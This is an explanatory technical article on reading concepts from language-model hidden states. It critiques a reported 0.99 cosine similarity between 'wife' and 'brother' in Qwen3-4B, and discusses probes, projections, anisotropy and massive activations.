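# Recovering concept distinctions from a language model's hidden states with trained probes and projections

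## What is a hidden state, and how is a concept read from it?

A language model converts text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and uses them to predict the next word. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, often want to know whether these vectors encode a particular distinction, such as wife versus brother or singular versus plural subject. They usually leave the model unchanged and use its vectors to train a much smaller classifier, which outputs a label, or a much smaller map, which outputs new vectors that make the distinction easier to measure.

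Comparing hidden-state vectors directly can mislead. *Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) reported a similarity of 0.99, on a scale with a maximum of 1, between the vectors for "wife" and "brother" in Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Yet the model continues "My wife is..." and "My brother is..." differently. Interpreting such a number requires understanding where the vectors come from and what each way of reading them measures.

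### From a sentence to next-token probabilities

Qwen3-4B is a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for models that generate text. It first splits its input into tokens. A short common word is usually one token, while a rarer word may need several. "Colosseum" takes four in one of the Llama models, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). If "My wife is" makes three tokens, it fills three token positions, and for each one the model looks up a row in a large table called the embedding matrix. The vocabulary has 151,669 tokens (Qwen Team, *Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025), and each row is a vector of 2,560 numbers. At this point, the vector for "wife" is the same in every sentence.

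The vectors then pass through 36 layers. A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It computes an update and adds it on, which Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes in essentially this form:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{layer}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the transformer's vector for one token position after layer $\ell$. Papers also call the hidden state an "activation" or, confusingly, an "embedding". The running sum at one position is the residual stream, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* likens to a memory shared by all the layers.

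The formula doesn't show that each layer also uses information from other positions, through a part called attention. Attention can draw only on the current position and earlier ones, so the hidden state at "My" is the same whether "wife" or "brother" follows. The vector at "is" starts as the embedding of "is" and contains no information about either word until attention brings it in from the previous position. The rest of the layer, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately.

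After the last layer come two more steps. A normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size, and the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token, turns the result into one score per token. Each score is the dot product of the normalised vector with that token's row. The softmax function then makes the scores positive and has them add up to 1:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{36})\big)$$

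Qwen3-4B uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The row for "wife" is therefore both the word's input vector and the direction that raises its score as the next word.

The model does all this at every position, not just the last. At "wife" it scores candidates for the third word, and "is" would be a good candidate after "My brother" too. At "is" it scores candidates for the fourth word, where the difference between a wife and a brother matters more. The phrase "the vector for wife" therefore doesn't specify which position or which layer the vector comes from. Even three tokens have 108 hidden states across 36 layers.

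### Comparing two hidden states

The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It divides the dot product by both vectors' lengths, so length doesn't affect the comparison. This is useful because lengths vary a great deal inside a network. Wind reports lengths of around 700 for Qwen3-4B's hidden states and around 1 for the unembedding rows.

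Cosine similarity depends heavily on whichever coordinates are largest. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, even though the sign of the second number always tells them apart. If the first number encodes something that two words share and the second encodes which word it is, cosine similarity reflects the shared part almost entirely.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) raises a more general worry about cosine similarity. It derives the cos
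similarities that certain regularised linear models produce (regularisation is a penalty that keeps trained weights small). For some of these models the similarities were not unique, and for others they depended on the choice of penalty. The derivation covers only linear models, but Steck and his co-authors expect similar side effects in deep networks, where they would be harder to trace because these networks combine several kinds of regularisation.

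### Probes and projections

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains to predict some property from hidden states. In the simplest case, a linear probe for a yes-or-no property, it has a weight vector $w$ with one number per coordinate, a single number $b$ called the bias, and a logistic function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

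An output above 0.5 counts as a yes. The probe divides the space of hidden states with one flat boundary and classifies each vector by the side it falls on. For the pair above, the weights (0, 5) and a bias of 0 give 0.993 for one vector and 0.007 for the other. The large shared coordinate has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the output.

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples. The language model is frozen, meaning its weights stay unchanged. High accuracy on the training examples proves very little, because a flat boundary in 2,560 dimensions can reproduce any assignment of yes and no to as many as 2,561 points, barring coincidences in how the points lie. A probe trained on a few hundred examples can therefore score 100% on them even if their labels are random. Probes should instead be judged by their accuracy on held-out data, which consists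 of examples not used in training.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, used this method for abstract concepts such as ambition. They had a language model write pairs of sentences from a common template, one with ambition in it and one without, and kept only the pairs whose sentences received opposite labels in a separate labelling step. That left 11,854 sentences. They used 70% to train the probes, 10% to validate them and 20% to test them, and fitted separate probes at every layer of Llama-3-8B. Probes applied to the last token's hidden state scored close to chance on the raw embedding and well above chance at every later layer. The embedding result is expected because the last token's embedding contains no information about the rest of the sentence.

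The idea of fitting classifiers to a network's intermediate layers goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which dealt with image recognition. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a system without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, the probes' validation error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer probed.

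That fall is possible because later layers can make information easier for a classifier to use, even though no layer can add information about the photograph that the layer before it lacked. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and a printout of the same picture's raw bytes. The printout holds at least as much information, but only the picture would help someone recognize the danger in time to run. A linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can read a distinction from a layer, so a layer can score low even if it contains all the information. (In a language model, the limit on adding information applies to all positions taken together. A single position can gain information, as the one at "is" does, because attention brings it in from other positions.) A high score raises a different doubt, because the probe may have learned the distinction from its own training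 labels.

A projection maps each hidden state to a new vector, rather than to a label or probability as a probe does. Researchers judge it by the distances or cosine similarities between the new vectors. Here "projection" means any trained map of this kind, including a small neural network, which is broader than its meaning in linear algebra. For example, a map that deletes the first coordinate turns (100, 1) and (100, −1) into 1 and −1, which lowers their cosine similarity from 0.9998 to −1. A projection doesn't need a predefined list of categories, so it suits tasks such as finding the stored item nearest to a query. Researchers still have to choose which vectors should end up close together, and that choice shapes the result as labels shape a probe.

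### The logit lens

The logit lens is a readout that needs no training. It takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding. This ranks the vocabulary by how strongly the state at that layer predicts each token.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, with examples from GPT-2. For a text that broke off at "We train GPT-3, an aut", the early layers favoured an ending that would make "autoreceptor", and later ones settled on "autoregressive". The lens works because all hidden states have the same size and because layers add to the vector instead of rewriting it, so a direction tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. This isn't guaranteed, however. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a network could rotate all its vectors at each layer without losing any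 information, and the lens would then produce nonsense.

Even in ordinary models, readings from early layers are poor because training never fitted intermediate states to the unembedding. Partly for that reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, limits its logit-lens analysis to the last ten layers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) trained a correction for each layer of a frozen model. This gave more reliable readings but lost the logit lens's main advantage, which is that it needs no training. The Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* instead estimates the correction by averaging, over a thousand prompts, how a small change at one layer alters the final one. The plain lens provides limited evidence in any case,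 because a token that ranks first at layer 10 may rank lower later and, as Lincroft and colleagues note, information that the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

### Three meanings of "collapse"

Researchers who say a model "collapses" two concepts may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

The mildest form is geometric collapse, which Wind measured. Different inputs get vectors with a cosine near 1, but the vectors still clearly differ. For example, two vectors of length 700 with a cosine of 0.99 are about 99 units apart.

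A distinction can also be present in the hidden states but absent from the model's next-token output. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial sequences, each generated by a process whose current state an observer has to infer from the tokens so far. For one of these processes, an ideal observer has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token but different predictions about what comes after. Linear regression recovered the arrangement of the 36 belief states from the concatenated hidden states of all layers, but not from those of the last layer alone. The transformer could drop the distinctions in the last layer because the final hidden state at a position feeds only the unembedding, while later positions draw on the layers below.

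A model's output can also fail to reflect information in its final hidden state. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) followed Pythia-6.9B through training and tested whether it matched verbs to singular and plural subjects. At step 512, a linear probe on the final hidden states could identify the subject's number almost perfectly, but the model chose between verb forms such as "is" and "are" no better than chance. The probe could use any direction that separated the labels, while the model's choice depended on the difference between the unembedding rows of the two verb forms, a direction that was not yet aligned with the singular–plural distinction. The paper calls such information "available" but not "natively expressed". The gap was widest early in training and later closed on several tasks, so the example gives little evidence of how often finished models behave this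 way.

The strictest meaning is information loss, where the two vectors are identical, or so close that the computer's rounding makes them identical. No probe or projection can then separate them, because a function always gives the same output for the same input. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts have probability zero of producing exactly the same final hidden state at the last token. The proof applies to standard decoder-only transformers with smooth components, random starting weights and ordinary gradient training. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two vectors less than one millionth apart, their threshold for a collision. The theorem sets no minimum distance, and it does not cover quantisation, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory. Still, the 99 units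 implied by a cosine of 0.99 are about a hundred million times the one-millionth threshold.

Two hidden states can differ even if the cosine between them is 1 and they yield the same next-token probabilities. For example, if you double a hidden state in the last layer, the cosine between the old and new vectors is exactly 1, and the final normalisation cancels the doubling, so the next-token probabilities are practically unchanged. A probe that measured length would still distinguish the two vectors.

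## What happened when "wife" and "brother" were compared inside Qwen3-4B?

Mark Wind found the similarity of 0.99 between "wife" and "brother" while looking for a fault in a memory system. His paper *Prometheus Mind* (January 2026) describes giving Qwen3-4B a memory for facts about its user without changing the model's weights. The memory uses 11 small networks, called adapters, that work with the model's vectors. They take up 530 megabytes, about 7% of the model's size, and deleting them restores the original model. Wind built them with Anthropic's Claude on a single NVIDIA Jetson, a small computer for running AI outside data centres. Each adapter took two to five minutes to train.

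The system stores a fact as an entity, a relation and a value. If a user writes "My husband Mark is a doctor", it records that the user's spouse is Mark and that Mark's profession is doctor. If the user later asks where the husband works, the system looks up the user's spouse, finds Mark, and looks for a city stored under Mark. When it finds an answer, it feeds the unembedding row for the answer's token back into the model at layer 35 of 36, and the model uses the answer in its reply.

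The system has to get the relation right, because a wife filed under "sibling" won't turn up when the user asks about a spouse. During development, the relation classifier couldn't tell "wife" from "brother", so Wind compared their hidden states to find out why.

### The similarity scores

Wind reports cosine similarities for three pairs of words, along with a rough expectation for each:

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Expected |
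|---|---|---|
| wife and brother | 0.99 | Low |
| city and profession | 0.97 | Low |
| Paris and London | 0.98 | Medium |

These correspond to angles of about 8, 14 and 11 degrees. The model still continues sentences about a wife and a brother differently, so Wind concludes that the vectors preserve a distinction that cosine similarity hides.

However, a high cosine alone doesn't explain why a classifier would fail. A trained classifier can give the shared part of the vectors a weight of zero, as the probe for (100, 1) and (100, −1) did. Such weights may be hard to learn when the differences are small compared with vectors of length 700, and a classifier that only compared cosines would have little information for separating the vectors. Wind doesn't specify how the failing classifier worked.

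The scores are also hard to interpret because Wind doesn't report the layer the hidden states came from, their token position, or the text surrounding the words. The layer matters because the same words are far apart at the start of the network, where Wind reports an average similarity of only 0.094 between the input embeddings of distinct words. The similarity must therefore rise later in the network, but without the layer number, readers can't tell whether 0.99 is typical of the whole network or only part of it.

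The token position of the vectors matters just as much. If Wind took them at "is" rather than at the nouns, both started from the same embedding, and some similarity would be unsurprising. Surrounding text can also raise the score, since attention adds information from the same neighbouring words when two words appear in the same sentence frame. Feeding a word in alone avoids this, but the word may then occupy the first position, where hidden states are often unusual.

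Wind also gives no baseline for unrelated words. "Low" and "medium" are intuitions about meaning, and the cosines in a given layer may not follow them. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.99 between randomly paired hidden states at one layer of Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family. If the same is true of the layer Wind used, 0.99 is typical for two random tokens there and isn't evidence of a particular similarity between "wife" and "brother".

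### Wind's explanation

Wind's explanation is that the model has learned what kind of word "wife" and "brother" are. To test this, Wind applied singular value decomposition to the hidden states of a set of relation words. This technique finds the direction that accounts for the most variation among the vectors, then the best direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The top direction accounted for 49.3% of the variance, and the top three for 86.4%.

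Wind attributes the 86.4% to a "relationship noun" direction that the words roughly share. In this interpretation, small components at right angles to that direction encode which relationship each word names, but cosine similarity mostly reflects the large shared part. Wind suggests that this overlap helps the model generate text, because it can treat words in the same category alike, but makes it harder for anyone to tell those words apart.

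The geometry is possible, but the figures don't establish it. The top three directions hold what the words share only if Wind left the average vector in the data, which the paper doesn't specify. Wind also doesn't list the words or give their number. With four words, three directions would capture most of the variance almost automatically, because four vectors can vary in at most four directions. The same share for several hundred words would be a real finding.

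The explanation also fits some pairs better than others. "Wife" and "brother" are ordinary relationship nouns, but "city" and "profession" are relations only in that the memory system uses them as labels. "Paris" and "London" are not relations at all, yet they score 0.98, perhaps because place names share a direction of their own. Comparing words across categories would help test the explanation, but Wind reports no such pair. If a relationship-noun direction is responsible for the 0.99, "wife" and "Paris" should score much lower than "wife" and "brother".

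### Training a projection to undo the collapse

To get vectors that differed more clearly, Wind used a projection $f_\theta$ with adjustable weights $\theta$. Its output is the same size as the hidden state it takes in.

A projection needs a target, and Wind took it from the input embeddings, on the grounds that they keep words distinct because they precede the abstractions that cause the collapse. Training starts with two words, $i$ and $j$. Their hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ go through the map, and the cosine similarity between the two outputs gives one number. The cosine similarity between the words' input embeddings, $e_i$ and $e_j$, gives another. The loss is the squared gap between the two numbers, averaged over the pairs:

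$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{mean}_{(i,j)}\Big[\cos\big(f_\theta(h_i), f_\theta(h_j)\big) - \cos(e_i, e_j)\Big]^2$$

Suppose the hidden states for "wife" and "brother" have a similarity of 0.99 and their embeddings have a similarity of 0.10. Wind doesn't give the target for this pair, so the 0.10 is invented. If the map's outputs also had a similarity of 0.99, the pair would add 0.79 to the sum of squared gaps. If training lowered that similarity to 0.15, the pair would add only 0.0025. The loss depends only on the angles between outputs, so the map doesn't have to reproduce the embeddings. Rotating all the outputs together or stretching any of them wouldn't change the loss.

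The average similarity between distinct words fell from 0.981 before the projection to 0.094 after it, matching the average target. Averages can match even when individual pairs have large errors. In an appendix, Wind reports a loss of 0.008 after 150 passes through the data, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.09 per pair, nearly as large as the average target. The appendix also gives a correlation of 0.94 between the projected similarities and their targets, so the map largely reproduced which pairs were closer and which were further apart.

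Wind doesn't report how the projection performed on words outside its training set. The drop in similarity was measured on 500 word pairs, and the inventory of adapters also lists 500 examples for this projection, so the test pairs were probably the training pairs. As few as 33 different words can make 500 pairs, and the projection has at least 6.5 million weights, which may be enough to fit almost any target for so small a set. A fair test would use words that were absent from training, since the projection could still handle a new pairing of two familiar words by relying on what it had memorised about each.

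Another adapter in the same project shows why such a test matters. Wind first trained a small network to produce the vectors that carry answers back into the model. It got all 68 of its training facts right and none of the 8 held-out ones. Wind concluded that the network had memorised its examples and replaced it with the unembedding rows, which need no training and got 7 of 8 facts right. Wind acknowledges that eight cases are too few for statistical confidence, but the drop is a strong reason not to judge these small networks on their training data.

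Qwen3-4B uses one matrix for input and output, so those unembedding rows are also the projection's target. Wind's description of the embeddings as coming before the model's abstractions is only partly right. They are the first vectors in the network, but pretraining also shaped them to choose the next word from the last hidden state.

### The classifier that reached 99.7%

Wind reports that the relation classifier's accuracy rose from 50% to 99.7% with projections. The 99.7% appears to come from a different projection than the word-level one just described.

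Wind trained a separate projection for whole questions, using relation labels as targets instead of embedding similarities. The aim was to place questions about the same relation close together, whatever their wording. In Wind's example, "Where does my wife live?" should match "Where does my brother live?" because both ask for a city. For that pair, the sentence-level projection learns to discard the difference between a wife and a brother, which the word-level projection was meant to recover.

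The only adapter in Wind's inventory with an accuracy of 99.7% is a network that identifies the relation in a question. Its input is a sentence vector that has already passed through a projection. The labels are therefore used twice, first to train the sentence-level projection to group the questions and then to train the classifier to name the groups. If the projection separates the groups well, high accuracy from the classifier is not surprising. It would be informative if the test questions were new to both networks, but Wind doesn't describe a held-out set for either. The projection had 683 examples and the classifier 916, and Wind doesn't state how far the two sets overlap.

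The starting figure of 50% is also puzzling, because Wind calls it "random chance due to collapse", yet the inventory lists 17 classes for this classifier. Random guessing among 17 equally common classes would be right about 6% of the time. Chance would be 50% if the classifier chose between two equally common options, such as wife and brother, or if half the examples belonged to one class and the classifier always picked it. If the test used 17 balanced classes, the classifier could already extract a good deal of information from the unprojected states, and the collapse did less harm than Wind suggests. The improvement is hard to interpret without knowing which test Wind ran.

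### Relation classification in the full system

Wind also tested the whole system on a purpose-built benchmark of 132 cases containing 203 facts. The cases range from simple statements to sentences with several subjects. The system found the right entity for 82.3% of the facts and the exact value for 80.8%, but the right relation for only 47.3%. It got every part right for 37.4%. Wind calls relation classification the main bottleneck and attributes 64 of 72 extraction errors to it, although 47.3% accuracy on 203 facts would imply about 107 wrong relations.

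The drop from 99.7% to 47.3% looks like a refutation of the projection, but the two figures measure different tasks. The higher one concerns questions, while the benchmark score concerns relations that the system extracts from statements. Wind lists two other adapters for statements:

| Adapter's task | Input | Examples | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the relation in a question | Projected sentence vector | 916 | 99.7% |
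| Identify the relation in a statement | Vectors for the value and its context | 200 | 100% |
| Identify the relation from nearby words | Three tokens on either side | 180 | 82% |

Wind doesn't list a projected vector as the input to either statement adapter, so the adapters' mistakes may have nothing to do with the word-level or sentence-level projection. One adapter scored 100% on its own examples and the other 82%, but the system that relied on them chose the right relation less than half the time, so the accuracies in this inventory predict little about how well the system performs. The 99.7% for questions comes from the same inventory and should be read with the same caution.

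Many of the errors came from harder sentences. On the 54 easy cases, the system extracted 85.2% of facts completely and correctly answered 94.4% of the questions about them. On the 36 hard cases, which include informal phrasing and missing subjects, the figures were 5.6% and 19.4%. In one failure that Wind analyses, the system read "I love hiking and my sister Sarah" and recorded Sarah as an interest instead of a sibling. Wind attributes this to "sister" falling outside the window of three tokens around the name. But "sister" comes immediately before "Sarah", so the error must have another cause, perhaps how the adapter read the word.

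The most direct evidence on spouses and siblings is a breakdown of answers by relation, in which the system correctly answered all four questions about a spouse and five of the six about a sibling. Some questions were direct, and others required a further step, such as finding the spouse and then the spouse's profession. This is a good result, but Wind doesn't report whether the memory held both a spouse and a sibling in each case. If it held only one relative, the system would have had less opportunity to confuse the two.

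Wind acknowledges that all the experiments used one model, that the memory never held more than 88 entities, and that the project included none of the standard memory benchmarks. Wind suggests that the collapse could affect any application that compares hidden states by cosine similarity, and that projections trained on input embeddings may help, but does not claim that the adapters would transfer unchanged to other model families. Transfer would need testing even within the Qwen3 family, because the Qwen Team used a single matrix for input and output only in the three smallest models, those with up to 4 billion parameters. The dense models with 8 billion or more parameters have separate matrices, so a projection trained on the input embeddings would no longer have the output matrix as its target.

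## Why do the hidden states of different words look almost identical?

Two vectors have a cosine near 1 whenever they share a component much larger than their differences. For example, suppose three vectors share a component of length 10 and each also has its own component of length 1, with all four components at right angles to one another. Only the shared component contributes to the dot product of any two vectors, so the dot product is 10 × 10 = 100. Each vector has a squared length of 100 + 1 = 101, so every pair has a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99, which is the figure Wind reports for "wife" and "brother".

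Subtracting the average of the three vectors from each of them removes the shared component, because all three have the same amount of it. The first vector is left with two-thirds of its own component and minus one-third of each of the other two vectors' own components. The cosine between any two of the resulting vectors is −0.5. The subtraction takes no training and leaves the distances between the vectors unchanged, because it shifts them all by the same amount.

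The −0.5 comes from the number of vectors, not from how different the words are. With $n$ vectors built this way, the cosine after subtraction is $-1/(n-1)$, which for a hundred vectors is about −0.01. For any two different vectors it is −1, because their average lies halfway between them. To compare "wife" and "brother", a researcher therefore has to take the average from a much larger sample of words. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), a study of how models represent tokens, subtracts the mean before computing cosines. It follows Mu and Viswanath (2018), who found that word vectors share a mean direction and a few other strong directions that reflect a word's frequency more than its meaning.

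Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.98 are still a fifth of their length apart, which is 140 units for states of length 700. Wind gives that length when describing how the memory system feeds answers into layer 35, so the states used to compute the reported cosines may be longer or shorter.

Much of the shared component may have nothing to do with what the words mean, although Wind interprets the component as the model's abstraction of a "relationship noun".

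### Random words look alike too

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reported high cosines between the hidden states of unrelated words. Ethayarajh sampled words at random from a collection of sentences and averaged the cosines between their hidden states at each layer of three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The average would be about 0 if the states pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then climbed to almost 1 in layer 12, the last layer. This tendency to point in a few shared directions is called anisotropy, and Ethayarajh describes the states as occupying a narrow cone.

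A cosine therefore has to be compared with the average cosine between random words in its layer. If that average is 0.99, two occurrences of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than random words usually are, even though 0.95 is close to 1. For this reason, Ethayarajh subtracted the layer's average from each similarity score.

Holmström and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 at one layer of Qwen3-8B. Across the Qwen3 family, including Qwen3-4B, the average rises quickly over the early layers, stays high through the middle of the network and drops sharply in the last two layers. In a layer that averages 0.99, "city" and "profession", with a cosine of 0.97, would be less alike than the average pair of random tokens.

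Wind also provides a rough baseline, an average cosine of 0.981 between distinct words before the projection. The cosine is about 0.01 higher for "wife" and "brother", about 0.01 lower for "city" and "profession", and the same for "Paris" and "London", so none of the three pairs stands out. How much this counts against the relationship-noun explanation depends on which words were averaged, and Wind doesn't list them. If they were all relation words, that explanation predicts the high average. If they were a mixture, most of the shared component must be something more general.

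Comparing "wife" and "brother" with "Paris" would be more informative after subtracting the mean hidden state. If that mean is taken at one layer over thousands of words of every kind, subtracting it removes the component all words share. A component specific to relationship nouns would mostly remain, because few words in the sample have it. It would keep "wife" and "brother" much closer to each other than to "Paris".

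### A few coordinates can produce most of the cosine

The shared component may be concentrated in only some of the vector's coordinates. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so a researcher can compute how much each coordinate contributes to it.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, averaged these terms over 500,000 random pairs of tokens in four models whose hidden states have 768 coordinates. In GPT-2's last layer, one coordinate accounted for 76% of the average cosine, and three accounted for 97%. In two layers of XLNet, another of the four models, a single coordinate accounted for at least 99%. The older GloVe and word2vec vectors, which are the same for a word in every context, had no such outliers. Their largest coordinates accounted for about 10% and 3%, respectively, of a much lower average cosine.

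An outlier coordinate can distort cosines in two ways. If it is large but nearly constant, it pushes every cosine towards 1 without much effect on which pairs score higher than others. If it is large and varies from token to token, it can determine the ranking. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for the second effect by deleting the coordinates that contributed most and recomputing the cosines. In GPT-2's last layer, after they deleted three coordinates, the new cosines accounted for only 23% of the variance in the old ones. In XLNet's last layer, deleting a single coordinate reduced this to 3%, which means that the original similarity rankings had depended mostly on that coordinate.

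Subtracting the mean fully removes a shared component only if every vector has the same amount of it. If the amounts in the three-vector example were 5, 10 and 15 instead of 10 each, subtracting the mean would leave −5, 0 and 5. The first and third vectors would then have a cosine of −0.99, and each would have a cosine of −0.08 with the second. These cosines mostly reflect how much of the shared component each vector had, rather than the vectors' individual components.

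Standardising fixes this by also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates vary equally. If each of the four directions in the example is a coordinate, the cosines become −0.67 for the outer pair and −0.41 for the other two, and the individual components affect the cosines again. Timkey and van Schijndel tested the method on four sets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. Standardising brought the models' cosines closer to the human ratings in all layers but the early layers of BERT. Mean subtraction alone also helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier coordinates vary most.

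They also tested whether the outlier coordinates matter to the model's predictions by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in one of the last four layers and measuring how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine similarity had almost no effect on these probabilities.

That result doesn't carry over to every model or every depth. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, zeroed single coordinates at every layer of Qwen3-8B and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Zeroing the most important coordinate for each subject reduced average accuracy from 73% to 22%, about what guessing among four options gives. Zeroing the hundredth most important reduced it by only 1.3 points. Choosing the most important of several thousand coordinates using 50 questions per subject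 inflates the drop somewhat, but luck can't explain a 51-point drop. The most important coordinates also tended to be large. The 100 coordinates with the highest average magnitude included 89% of the ten most important ones.

Timkey and van Schijndel changed one late layer, where the model had little left to compute, whereas Roh and colleagues removed a coordinate from the whole network, along with everything that later layers would have built on it. The model may therefore need an outlier coordinate in earlier layers even if it can do without it near the end. That doesn't mean the coordinate identifies the word, because a model can depend heavily on a number that is the same for every word.

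### The first token's state is nearly constant

Qwen3-4B contains an extreme case of such a constant. Massive activations are extremely large values in a few coordinates of a few tokens' hidden states, and in this model they appear on the first token. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced them to layer 7. Before layer 7, the first token's state is about as long as the other tokens' states. In layer 7, a normalisation step amplifies certain coordinates of the first token, and the multilayer perceptron then multiplies the effect, making the state hundreds of times larger than in the layer before. Later layers add comparatively little, so the large values persist.

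Once this has happened, the first token's state is nearly the same whatever the text. Shi and colleagues gave the model maths problems, logic puzzles, common-sense questions and passages to continue, from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens long. From layer 7 on, the first-token states for different inputs pointed in almost the same direction. Qwen3-4B has no special start marker, so its first token is whatever word or fragment the text begins with. The similarity would be unsurprising in models that put the same marker before every text, as some do.

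*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why the first position is special. The first token has no earlier positions, so it can attend only to itself, and attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map moves almost any starting vector towards a particular direction. An early multilayer perceptron then produces an output that grows roughly with the square of the vector's alignment with that direction. The same few coordinates grow each time, in nearly fixed proportions.

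To check how general this is, Sun and colleagues placed every token in the vocabulary at the first position. In Qwen3-8B, 99.93% of them developed massive activations there, but tokens rarely did so at later positions. Most of the exceptions across the models they tested were rare characters from scripts with little training data. The large values also appeared in layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, and the last two layers cancelled them by adding large values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the states that developed massive activations pointed in varied directions before the jump, and the cosine similarities between them approached 1 after it.

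The same position effect appears in older models. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in most layers of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two tokens in the first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 between tokens elsewhere.

This could explain why the states of "wife" and "brother" look alike. If Wind fed each word into the model alone, each was the first token, and their states would look alike from layer 7 on whether or not the words were related in meaning. The same would be true of "wife" and "carburettor", if the comparison used the first token of each. Shi and colleagues tested no single-word inputs, but their results are still relevant because the hidden state of "wife" is the same whether the word is alone or begins a thousand-token text.

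Wind's cosines are a little too low to fit the hypothesis well. A cosine between 0.97 and 0.99 corresponds to a shared component about 6 to 10 times as long as the rest of the vector. If the shared component were 100 times as long, the cosine would be 0.9999. A massive activation at full strength should therefore give cosines that round to 1.00, unless the proportions among its large coordinates vary enough to lower them. Wind's figures would fit the hypothesis more easily if the states came from the end of the network, after the last layers had cancelled much of the massive activation.

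To test whether the states look alike because each word is in the first position, we can compare them, layer by layer, with the states at the same words mid-sentence, as in "Yesterday my wife called". If the cosine between "wife" and "brother" is far lower mid-sentence, the first position caused the similarity. The lengths of the states would be a second check, because in the middle layers a state with a massive activation is hundreds of times longer than an ordinary one.

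Shi and colleagues deleted the constant from a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B by zeroing the largest coordinates of the first token's state, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 87% to 29%. The state hardly varies with the input, so it can't supply much information about the question, but other tokens use it as a reference point for attention.

### One very long vector doesn't make the others similar

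Massive activations also have a mathematical consequence that can look like an explanation for all the other tokens. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, stack the hidden states of one prompt into a matrix $X$, with one row per token. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, measures how much of the matrix lies along a single direction. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first row and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let $\alpha$ be the average squared cosine between the first row and each other row, with longer rows counting for more. Then

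$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

The proof uses the fact that $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest sum of squares we can get by projecting every row onto a single direction. Projecting onto the direction of the first row gives $M$ from that row and $\alpha R$ from the rest, so $\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$.

The squared lengths of all the rows add up to $M + R$, so the top direction holds at least $(M + \alpha R)/(M + R)$ of the total. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, where the first token's hidden state has length 1,000 and the other 99 have length 10. Then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 9,900, so the top direction holds at least 99% of the total even if $\alpha$ is zero. If the first hidden state also had length 10 and all the hidden states were at right angles to each other, the top direction would hold 1%.

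The bound was nearly exact when measured in the middle layers of Pythia 410M. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first multilayer perceptron's contribution to the start token in Llama 3 8B, which prevented the massive activation from forming. The concentration in one direction then disappeared, so the long vector was the cause of that concentration, at least in that model.

None of this shows that different words have similar states. In the example, the 99 ordinary tokens can all be at right angles to one another, with cosines of exactly 0, while one direction still holds 99% of the matrix. The theorem compares one long vector with the rest of its prompt, but the puzzle about "wife" and "brother" concerns two states of ordinary or equal length. The two are easy to confuse because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use "anisotropy" for the share held by the top direction, while Ethayarajh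 used it for the average cosine.

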